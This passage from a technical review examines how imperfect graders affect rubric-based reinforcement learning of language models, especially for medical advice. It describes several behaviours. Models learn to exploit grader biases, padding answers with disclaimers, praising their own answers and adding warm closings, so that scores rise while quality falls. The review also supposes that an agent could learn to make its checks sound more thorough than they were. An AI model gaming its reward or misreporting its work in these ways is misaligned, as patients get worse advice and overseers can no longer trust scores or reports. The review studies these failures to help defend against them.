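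Zhu and Kang took their wrong labels from the mistakes of the model they trained, so most of the labels were active. The model could easily reproduce these labels, and it received about two and a half times as much reward on them as on correct ones.

### Random flips and consistent mistakes

Independent flips and consistently wrong labels may therefore have different effects. Gupta and Joshi (2026) use this distinction to reconcile the two sides in *Checking the Checkers*, their review of 58 studies. They conclude that random flips mostly slow learning, while wrong labels that follow the model's own errors steadily lower its accuracy. Errors that the model can learn to trigger for extra reward are even more dangerous.

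The distinction explains some of the difference, but several experiments don't fit it well. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues, who reversed every verdict on a random 40% of questions. $J$ was −1 on those questions and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. When they reversed the verdicts on 50% of questions, so that $J$ averaged zero, the model learned nothing.

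The average probably matters here because the reversed questions look like all the others, so what the model learns from the others carries over to them. Yang and colleagues observed something similar with half the labels wrong. Accuracy on the mislabelled questions at first rose about as fast as on the others, but later fell behind.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested consistently wrong labels more directly by replacing the correct answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer in up to 90% of training problems. With 30% of labels wrong, most models scored close to those trained on correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Llama models did worse in those subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles.

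The Qwen models did much better than we would expect if consistent mistakes were always destructive. Perhaps this is because correct answers to different problems share methods, while wrong answers have little in common. The two studies' results may also differ less than their conclusions, because Zhu and Kang count any loss compared with clean data as damage, even 1.5 points, while Rahman and colleagues describe results close to those with clean data as robust.

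A model's prior knowledge affects how well it learns from wrong labels. Llama earned almost the same training reward in mathematics at every noise level, which suggests that it memorised wrong answers as easily as right ones. After Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on mathematical text and then on worked reasoning, it improved with 70% of labels wrong, which the standard version had failed to do.

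It also matters whether errors affect single answers or whole groups. In an experiment by Plesner and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though $J$ was higher. GRPO's use of group averages may explain this. If all eight answers in a group are good and the grader wrongly fails one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. If the grader wrongly fails all eight, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update. In the theory, graders make independent mistakes on individual answers, which are the more harmful kind.

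In practice, a $J$ above zero may not be enough for training to improve a model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which graders with an accuracy of 81% or less left the model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. Graders who agree on 71% of cases have an inferred accuracy of about 82%, close to the lower group. Real graders' mistakes are rarely purely random, so the study does not refute the equation, but it is a reason not to rely on the equation too much.

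Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Some of these models may have been trained on the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each one. Training on random rewards also raised its score on that test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, even though random rewards have a $J$ of zero and the model should learn nothing from them.

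Grading errors may do more harm when a model is trained on decisions than when it is trained on mathematics. Wrong answers to different mathematics problems are usually unrelated, but graders who accept medical advice that isn't urgent enough will make the same mistake with many patients. The effects of those mistakes on training would then add up instead of cancelling out.

### Correcting for known error rates

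If developers know how often a grader errs, they can correct for it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. With a false-pass rate $\rho_0$ and a false-fail rate $\rho_1$, the backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

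For the grader that passes 91% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, a pass becomes 0.70/0.61 ≈ 1.15 and a fail becomes −0.30/0.61 ≈ −0.49. On average, a good answer gets 1 and a bad one gets 0, as with a perfect grader. But the correction does not identify which verdicts are wrong. It also makes the rewards vary more, especially when the denominator $J$ is small.

The forward correction needs only the false-fail rate, $\rho_1$. It gives a pass a weight of $\rho_1$ and a fail a weight of $\rho_1 - 1$, here 0.09 and −0.91. The average weight is zero for a good answer and $-J$ for a bad one. Cai and colleagues use the corrected values in place of GRPO's advantages, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would cancel either correction.

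Both methods worked well on injected noise. With false-pass and false-fail rates of 10% and 20%, models trained with either method scored close to what they reached with correct rewards. In a harder test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the false-fail rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a false-pass rate of 20% for both. Without correction, the model's average score on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3 to 17.6. It rose to 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one.

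The fall does not fit Rad and colleagues' equation, since $J$ was 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for the rest. One possible reason is that the noise the model received was not random. The researchers used the content of each answer to decide whether to flip its verdict, so the same answer to a problem always received the same verdict.

Small errors in the assumed rates did little harm to the forward correction. The backward correction became worse when Cai and colleagues overestimated the rates, because it then divided by too small a number.

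The forward correction was also tested on the real mistakes of a rule-based mathematics checker, where it raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over uncorrected rewards. A small language model rechecked a random sample of the answers the checker had rejected, and the number it accepted was used to estimate the checker's false-fail rate. Using a language model's verdicts as the reward did worse than the rule-based checker for all four models, and lowered the Llama model's score from 12.6 to 8.7.

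The correction fails when the grader is wrong about particular questions, because an overall error rate doesn't show which questions have the wrong label. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rate on data with 50% wrong labels, but it brought no consistent improvement. On their database queries, models trained with the correction were still 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on corrected data.

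The error rates are hard to know for decisions. HealthBench's agreement figures are consistent with a false-pass rate from 0 to 48% and a false-fail rate from 0 to 14%. The forward correction is more practical because it needs only the false-fail rate, which has the narrower range. But even this range depends on assuming that graders' mistakes are independent. Sending rejected answers to a second grader helps only if that grader is more reliable, and there may be no such grader for a disputed decision.

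Gupta and Joshi report error rates for a weak language-model grader on medical rubrics of 10.3% for false passes and 6.8% for false fails, measured against a panel of stronger language models. Correcting the reward with these rates would bring it closer to the panel's verdicts, including any mistakes its members share. The rates can also change during training. In one study they cite, a checker correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

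$J$ differs between the criteria in a rubric. A criterion with weight $w$ contributes only $wJ$ to the expected difference in reward between an answer that meets it and one that doesn't. In the chest-pain rubric, the information and reasoning criteria both have a weight of 3. If $J$ is 0.9 for information and 0.5 for reasoning, they effectively count for 2.7 and 1.5. Random error therefore shifts training towards criteria that are easy to check. Dividing each weight by its $J$ would restore the balance but also amplify the noise in the least reliable verdicts.

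### Reliability within one prompt

The theory has two further consequences for rubric rewards, which come from analysis, not experiments. The first is that developers should use the earlier reliability estimate of 0.27 for HealthBench, not 0.39, because the answers in a GRPO group are all graded on the same criteria. This lowers $J$, which is roughly the square root of reliability, from 0.62 to 0.52. By the $1/J$ rule, training would then take about twice as long as with a perfect grader, instead of 1.6 times as long.

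Suppose a grader with a $J$ of 0.52 judges one good and one bad answer on a single criterion, and 77% of answers are good overall. It ranks the good answer higher 56% of the time, ranks the bad one higher 4% of the time, and gives both the same verdict the other 40% of the time. A grader with a $J$ of 0.62 would rank the good answer higher 64% of the time.

Even 0.27 may be too high, because some of the remaining agreement probably reflects differences between patients, some of whom are easier to advise well than others. The answers in a GRPO group are also more alike than those in HealthBench.

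### When J is negative for some decisions

A grader can have a good average $J$ and still be worse than chance on a particular kind of decision. This requires a systematic error, such as misreading a criterion the same way every time, because random error alone can reduce $J$ to zero, which is chance level, but not below.

Suppose 80% of patients with chest pain describe their symptoms fully, and the other 20% leave out something important. A good reply to the second group says to see a doctor tomorrow, but to go to the emergency department at once if the pain comes on at rest. A bad reply says only to see a doctor tomorrow. A grader who wants one clear instruction might prefer the bad reply.

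| | Full description | Missing information | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Bad replies passed | 10% | 70% | 22% |
| J | 0.85 | −0.30 | 0.62 |

The overall figure is the same as the estimate for HealthBench's physicians. If half of the replies in each group are good at the start, and training follows the equation separately for each patient, all replies become good for the first group and bad for the second. The overall share of good replies rises from 50% to 80%, and the grader's pass rate rises from 53% to 90%. Training looks successful by both averages, even though every patient in the second group now gets bad advice.

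This is an extreme case, since some of what the model learns from one group would carry over to the other. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, the model improved even though 40% of questions had reversed verdicts. But those questions were chosen at random, so the model could not recognise them. A model can easily tell when a patient has left out important information, and can learn to treat such patients differently.

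Some evidence suggests that training on a reversed rubric does damage. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, training on rubrics with negated criteria lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while training on incomplete rubrics did much less harm. Gupta and Joshi interpret this as the difference between a negative $J$ and a small positive one. However, the researchers reversed those rubrics deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often a negative $J$ arises by accident.

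Developers can check for the problem by measuring $J$ separately for each kind of decision, using replies whose quality experts have carefully established. With 50 good and 50 bad replies of one kind, the standard error of $J$ is at most 0.1, small enough to distinguish −0.3 from zero. Deciding which kinds to check is the hard part, because a set that mixes all patients together would show only the average, which would hide the problem.

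## How training exploits errors that graders share

Training changes the answers that graders judge. If graders share a bias, such as favoring long answers, the model learns to write more answers that they misjudge. The graders then make more mistakes than they did when developers tested them before training, and those mistakes raise the reward.

### Why bias accumulates and random error doesn't

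Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a grader's score as the sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{random error}$$

Bias depends on features of the answer, such as its length or tone, so a model can learn to write answers that increase it. The model can't do this with random error, which is unrelated to what the answer contains.

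In an invented example, graders of chest-pain advice score a reply 0.02 too high for every precaution it lists, such as avoiding heavy meals or keeping a phone nearby. A few precautions help the patient, but a long list makes the one instruction she needs harder to find.

| Precautions listed | True quality | Bias | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
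| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Suppose each score also contains a random error of about 0.13, as in the earlier example with a reliability of 0.6. A reply with 20 precautions then outscores a much better reply with 5 in about 71% of pairs. Averaging over 100 pairs reduces the random error in the gap between their scores to about 0.018, so the longer list almost certainly has the higher average.

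The model would not jump to 20 precautions at once. Suppose each training step makes every kind of reply more or less common in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average. The average of any feature then changes in proportion to its covariance with the score. For true quality $Q$ and bias $B$, this gives

$$\Delta \bar Q \propto \text{Var}(Q) + \text{Cov}(Q,B), \qquad \Delta \bar B \propto \text{Var}(B) + \text{Cov}(Q,B)$$

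Random error is independent of both quality and bias, so it drops out. While the model writes between 2 and 5 precautions, longer lists have higher quality and more bias, so the covariance is positive and the average quality and score both rise. Once half the replies list 10 precautions and half list 20, the variance of quality is 0.0056 and the covariance is −0.0075. The negative covariance outweighs the variance, so average quality falls while the average score keeps rising. A developer who watches only the score cannot see when quality starts to fall.

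### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training nobody can observe quality and bias separately, so Wang and colleagues added a known bias to the reward. One language model graded answers by the rubric, and another added 0.5 to the reward whenever it detected a particular feature. The features were specific words, warm closing phrases, praise of the answer within the answer, and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HealthBench conversations and a set of instruction-following tasks, with one feature per run.

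In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The total reward kept rising while the ordinary grader's score levelled off or fell. The model's HealthBench score was 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It reached only 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and 43.2 with a bonus for warm closings, and it fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

The model found some biases much sooner than others. Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio for each feature, comparing how often it appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

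| Training data | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

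There were only six runs, but their order within each dataset matches the covariance formula's prediction. A feature that tends to accompany good answers becomes more common as training reinforces those answers, and the bonus for the feature then drives its further spread. In the two runs without exploitation, the feature was probably too rare for the model to produce by chance. Biases toward features that often accompany quality may therefore be the most dangerous. A bias toward precautions is a likely example, since good medical advice usually contains some.

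### A weak training grader and a stronger panel

Real graders' biases are unknown, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training grader's verdicts with those of a stronger panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on medical and science questions. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and one with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive open model from OpenAI. The four runs otherwise used the same settings.

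Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria, wrongly passed 10.3% and wrongly failed 6.8%. The last two figures, which Gupta and Joshi quote as error rates, are shares of all verdicts, since the three add up to 100%. If about 29% of the criteria were truly met, roughly the share the panel credited to the untrained model, the false-pass rate was about 15% and the false-fail rate about 23%. That gives a $J$ of 0.62, the same as the estimate for HealthBench's physicians. If the grader's mistakes had been random, training would have been slow but would have kept improving the model.

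To measure what happened instead, Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to the same 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. They looked at criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,R}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria and prompts, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 for a new credit and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. Suppose the grader newly credits a reply about chest pain for information (weight 3), values (weight 1) and commitment (weight 1), and the panel unanimously rejects only the credit for information. The exploitation rate is then 3/5 = 60%.

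| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel rejected about two thirds of the credits the model had newly learned to earn. This rate rose by almost the same amount in larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because the panel rejects a credit only when all its members agree.

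The starting level of 39% is probably not all exploitation, however. A grader that makes random errors will sometimes pass a criterion it failed 25 steps earlier, even if the answer is no better, and many of these new passes will be wrong. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, so the rewards are useful additional evidence. In the medical run with the weak grader, the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the training grader's reward kept rising.

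HealthBench scores followed a similar path. With the weak grader, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper's text gives 25%, but its published scores give 19%). With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

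Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs into three kinds of grading failure. The examples here use the chest-pain rubric to illustrate them.

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The reply asks about pain at rest but not breathlessness, and passes on information |
| The grader treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The reply recommends a doctor tomorrow without weighing any risks, and passes on values |
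| The grader accepts something related but different | 29.4% | The reply describes emergency departments in general, and passes for setting out her options |

The weak grader gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but each type of error made up nearly the same share for both. These shares also barely changed during training or between medicine and science. This suggests that replacing a language model with a better one reduces the number of errors but leaves the same kinds. The method may explain part of this similarity, though. A language model described each failure and was told to leave out the topic and report only the logical structure, which makes failures in different fields look alike.

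### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important, and all graders that use the rubric share this bias. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this on the medical model trained with the strong grader. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it graded without the rubric.

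Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria for being correct or leaving something out. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training. The biggest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which the original model met 26% of the time and the trained model met 60% of the time. This is much like the invented example of the precautions, except that the graders here were applying the rubric as written.

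The apparent size of the reversal depends on the graders' instructions. Graders working without a rubric were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. The reversal was milder with HealthBench's rubrics, which put more weight on faults. Excluding ties, a majority of the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts with the rubric and the original model on 57% without it.

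*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum. Its researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics and tested them on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set is specific to each question and measures how much an answer covers. The second consists of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, and measures what the researchers call appropriateness, which is close to decision quality. Training the 4-billion-parameter model raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

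The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, and paraphrasing alone changed it by about 1 point. A reply to the patient with chest pain could therefore omit the advice about pain at rest, mention a blood test in passing, and still score about 6 points higher.

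The same paper tested both explanations by changing the reward:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness afterwards |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 |
| Same, with answers limited to half the length | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, where a group counts only if all its criteria are met | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for answering what was asked and staying in scope | 34.2 |
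| Rewritten groups plus that criterion | 43.1 |
| No training | 54.1 |

Both explanations seem partly right. Filling a gap in the rubric helped about as much as grouping the criteria, and doing both helped more than either alone. But even with the best of these rewards, the model's advice was less appropriate after training than before. Length alone explains little, since answers that were 42% shorter did almost as badly.

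### Why a related grader sees less of the damage

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the estimated damage depends heavily on which model grades. The training grader was Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model. When Doubao-lite, from the same family, graded the results, appropriateness fell by 8.2 points and coverage rose by 17.7. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another developer, graded them, appropriateness fell by 28.1 points and coverage rose by 5.5. A developer who checked the results with Doubao-lite would have seen a large gain in coverage and a modest loss of appropriateness.

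Doubao-lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro disagreed more after training. Doubao-lite passed but DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 27.5% of the physicians' criteria on the untrained model's answers, and 44 to 46% on the trained models' answers. If Doubao-lite were only more lenient by a constant amount, both graders would have found the same loss. We would expect the disagreement to grow if the model had learned to exploit errors that Doubao-lite shares with the training grader.

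DeepSeek-V4-Pro might instead have become unfairly strict as answers grew longer, and comparing the two graders cannot rule that out. A third grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, makes this less likely, because the appropriateness score it gave also fell by more than half, from 33.7 to 14.4.

### How far to trust the reference graders

These reference graders are all language models too. They may share errors with the training grader, in which case the damage is worse than reported, or they may be biased against the trained models' answers. To check for these problems, Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field.

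| Grader | Macro-F1, medicine | Macro-F1, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training grader) | 0.763 | 0.745 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training grader) | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| Members of the panel | 0.797–0.809 | 0.794–0.813 |
| All three panel members rejecting | 0.805 | 0.803 |

By the earlier conversion, a macro-F1 of 0.80 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, which is good for this kind of judgment. The check supports treating the panel as better than GPT-4o-mini, but not as better than GPT-OSS-120B, which matched the experts just as well. In the runs with the strong grader, the panel may therefore have been wrong about many of the 15 to 28% of new credits it rejected.

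The check also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had trained against these graders. A panel that is accurate on ordinary answers could still misjudge answers that training has shaped to score well with a grader. The same limitation applies to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (macro-F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.65), but no physician graded the trained models' answers.

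Reference graders can disagree sharply about such answers. When graders compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro credited the trained model's answers for completeness more than it penalized their length. In medicine, both graders preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

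The choice of final checker matters just as much in *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks require a conclusion that the evidence cannot support. One language model writes a rubric, another writes an answer designed to exploit it, and a third checks that answer against a list of permitted and prohibited claims. The attack succeeds if the checker finds the answer dishonest but it scores at least as high as an honest one. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, three setups of the final checker gave success rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%.

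The best reply to the objection comes from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which points out that a grader's fixed bias raises or lowers every score by the same amount. Such a bias cannot make the reference score rise and then fall while the training grader's score keeps rising. Only a bias that changes with the answers could do that. Together with the planted biases and the agreement between graders from several developers, this makes a decline in medical advice fairly certain. The size of the decline is much less certain, and in science even the direction of the change depends on the grader.

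### What the remedies achieve

Stronger graders have the best-documented effect. Using GPT-OSS-120B as the grader kept the exploitation rate low. It also reduced the fall in overall quality, as judged by graders without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the 7-point scale in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science. But a better grader cannot penalize faults that the rubric doesn't cover, and using it to grade every answer costs much more.

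Yang, Guo and colleagues kept a cheap grader and removed a random 30 or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers in a GRPO group faced the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. The idea is that a trick which satisfies one criterion no longer pays every time. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, served as the reference on separate tests. These are its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

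| | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late in training | Science, best score | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the score ended training 21.5 points below its peak when all criteria were used, and 16.4 points below when half were dropped. The improvement for smaller models ranged from 0 to 5.3 points. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because each criterion keeps the same relative weight when averaged over many steps, so the reward still favours the same biased answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues note that the method mainly adds noise to updates that depend heavily on one criterion.

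Another approach is to repair the rubric before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model wrote answers that met every criterion but did the task badly, and another revised the rubric to catch the defect, for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score in 77.1% of comparisons, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single step. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 tests. The accuracy figures are only indirect evidence, because a grader that is accurate on fixed answers can still train a model badly. The training results are more relevant, but they compare the method with other ways of writing rubrics and don't show that exploitation stopped.

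*ImpossibleRubrics* suggests that good rubrics can close specific loopholes, though most model-written ones don't. In one task, the evidence included no trials on whether the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the question required a single probability. The generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", so the dishonest answer scored 100 and the honest one 36. Across 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8 to 26% of rubrics, depending on the model that wrote them. On 45 harder tasks, the rates were 36 to 98%, but Qin and colleagues recorded no successes against rubrics based on a list of permitted and prohibited claims. That result is partly due to the test's design, because the checker used the same list to decide what was dishonest. For a real decision, someone would first have to write such a list.

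Stopping early avoids the decline altogether if developers know when to stop. The training grader's score is no help, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues instead use the model's own probabilities. They show it the rubric, let it write ten answers to each test question, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

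The logarithms are averages per word fragment, so long answers don't count for more. $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The method needs no second grader, but in all four runs $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak.

In three medical runs with the weak grader, stopping at this peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward, on a 100-point scale, compared with stopping at the best moment. Stopping when the training grader's score peaked would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The benefit is small here because the decline was small. It could be much larger in a run like the science one in *Rubric Dropout*, where the best score without dropout was 67.5 and the late average with half the criteria dropped was 57.4.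 Because 67.5 is the best of about 30 measurements, it somewhat overstates performance, but hardly by 10 points. But Yang, Guo and colleagues found the 67.5 peak with their expensive reference grader, and nobody has tested whether $\Delta$ would have found it.

$\Delta$ also cannot detect what the rubric leaves out, because it compares the model with its own behaviour under that rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end of training, yet graders without the rubric preferred the original model.

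Training logs can also show when exploitation begins. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares answers from early and late in training and looks for a trick that has become more common. Without access to the planted bonus, it located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps, and simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of six runs. However, each run had only one planted bias, while real graders have many, often weaker ones.

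### From single answers to sequences of decisions

These experiments graded single answers, mostly written by models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Many decisions take several steps, as when a doctor asks the patient with chest pain about her symptoms, decides which answers to follow up, and only then gives advice. None of these studies measured exploitation in such sequences, so their percentages and the timing of the decline can't be applied there.

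The mechanism should carry over, since it only requires that high-scoring behaviour is repeatedly selected and that the behaviour can increase a bias. A sequence of decisions may even offer more opportunities to exploit bias. If graders give too much credit for asking questions, a model could learn to keep asking them when the patient should already be on her way to hospital. An AI agent often also writes the record that graders read, so it could learn to make its checks sound more thorough than they were. If graders know how a case ended, outcome bias could teach the agent to prefer choices that usually end well but occasionally end in disaster.

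Rubrics for sequences can also omit more, such as timing. The chest-pain rubric gives credit for using the warning signs but has no criterion for when the system asks about them. A system could meet all six criteria even if it first gave a page of general advice and asked about pain at rest only in its last message.

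## Averaging several graders

Averaging several graders' verdicts reduces random error but not shared error. If their mistakes are independent, seven physicians with the modest level of agreement seen in HealthBench can together produce a fairly reliable grade. Language models' mistakes are not independent. In one study, a panel of nine models was equivalent to about two independent graders, and in another, a panel of ten was equivalent to about three and a half. Models trained against panels still picked up the errors that the panel's members shared.

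### The Spearman–Brown formula

Suppose again that each score is a shared part $T$ plus a random error, and that one grader's reliability is $\rho$. When $k$ graders score the same answer, their average keeps all of $T$, but the variance of the error shrinks to $1/k$ of its size because independent errors partly cancel. If one grader's score has a variance of 1, $T$ contributes $\rho$ to the variance of the average and the error contributes $(1-\rho)/k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

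$$R = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The table applies it to three of the reliabilities from earlier sections.

| Graders | Answers to the same prompt (0.27) | All HealthBench cases (0.38) | Checks for specific content (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
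| 7 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few graders. In the middle column, adding a second grader raises reliability by 0.17, while adding a seventh raises it by less than 0.03. A score's correlation with true quality is at most the square root of its reliability, so the maximum correlation is 0.62 with one grader, 0.81 with three, and 0.90 with seven.

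For GRPO, the first column applies, and reaching 0.8 takes eleven graders. If the reliability is 0.26 instead of 0.27, it takes twelve.

The formula requires independent errors and interchangeable graders. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to five language-model graders from different developers, but treats them as only approximately interchangeable and the result as an upper bound.

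### What a shared error does

If graders share an error, it becomes part of $T$, and averaging preserves it. Suppose the shared part of HealthBench's scores, 0.38 of the variance, consists of 0.25 from true quality and 0.13 from a bias that is unrelated to quality. The split is invented, but any split has a similar effect:

| Graders | Reliability | Correlation with quality if there were no bias | Actual correlation |
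|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Averaging still helps because it removes random error. But as the number of graders grows, the average approaches quality plus bias rather than true quality, even though its reliability approaches 1.

Outcome bias is a more extreme case. In Aiyer and colleagues' experiment, the outcome alone would give ratings a reliability of 0.18, even if all the decisions were equally good. The average of twenty such ratings would have a reliability of 0.81 but contain no information about the quality of the decisions.

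A majority vote can even make a shared error worse. Suppose each grader wrongly passes 80% of the chest-pain replies that ask about pain at rest but not about breathlessness. The average verdict on these replies stays at 0.80 however many graders there are, but a majority vote passes 94% of them with five graders and 98% with nine.

Error shared by all the graders cannot be detected from their scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* by showing that the scores stay the same if an answer's true quality rises by any amount and every grader's error falls by the same amount. Disagreement between graders measures only the part of the error that averaging removes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the related point that clustered errors can raise Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability.

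Measuring the graders' shared error therefore requires a reference from outside the panel, but a single imperfect reference exaggerates that error. When the reference is wrong about an answer, every correct grader appears to make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors would solve this problem, but such references are hard to find for open-ended answers. Scores from their two reference models had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

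### The effective number of graders

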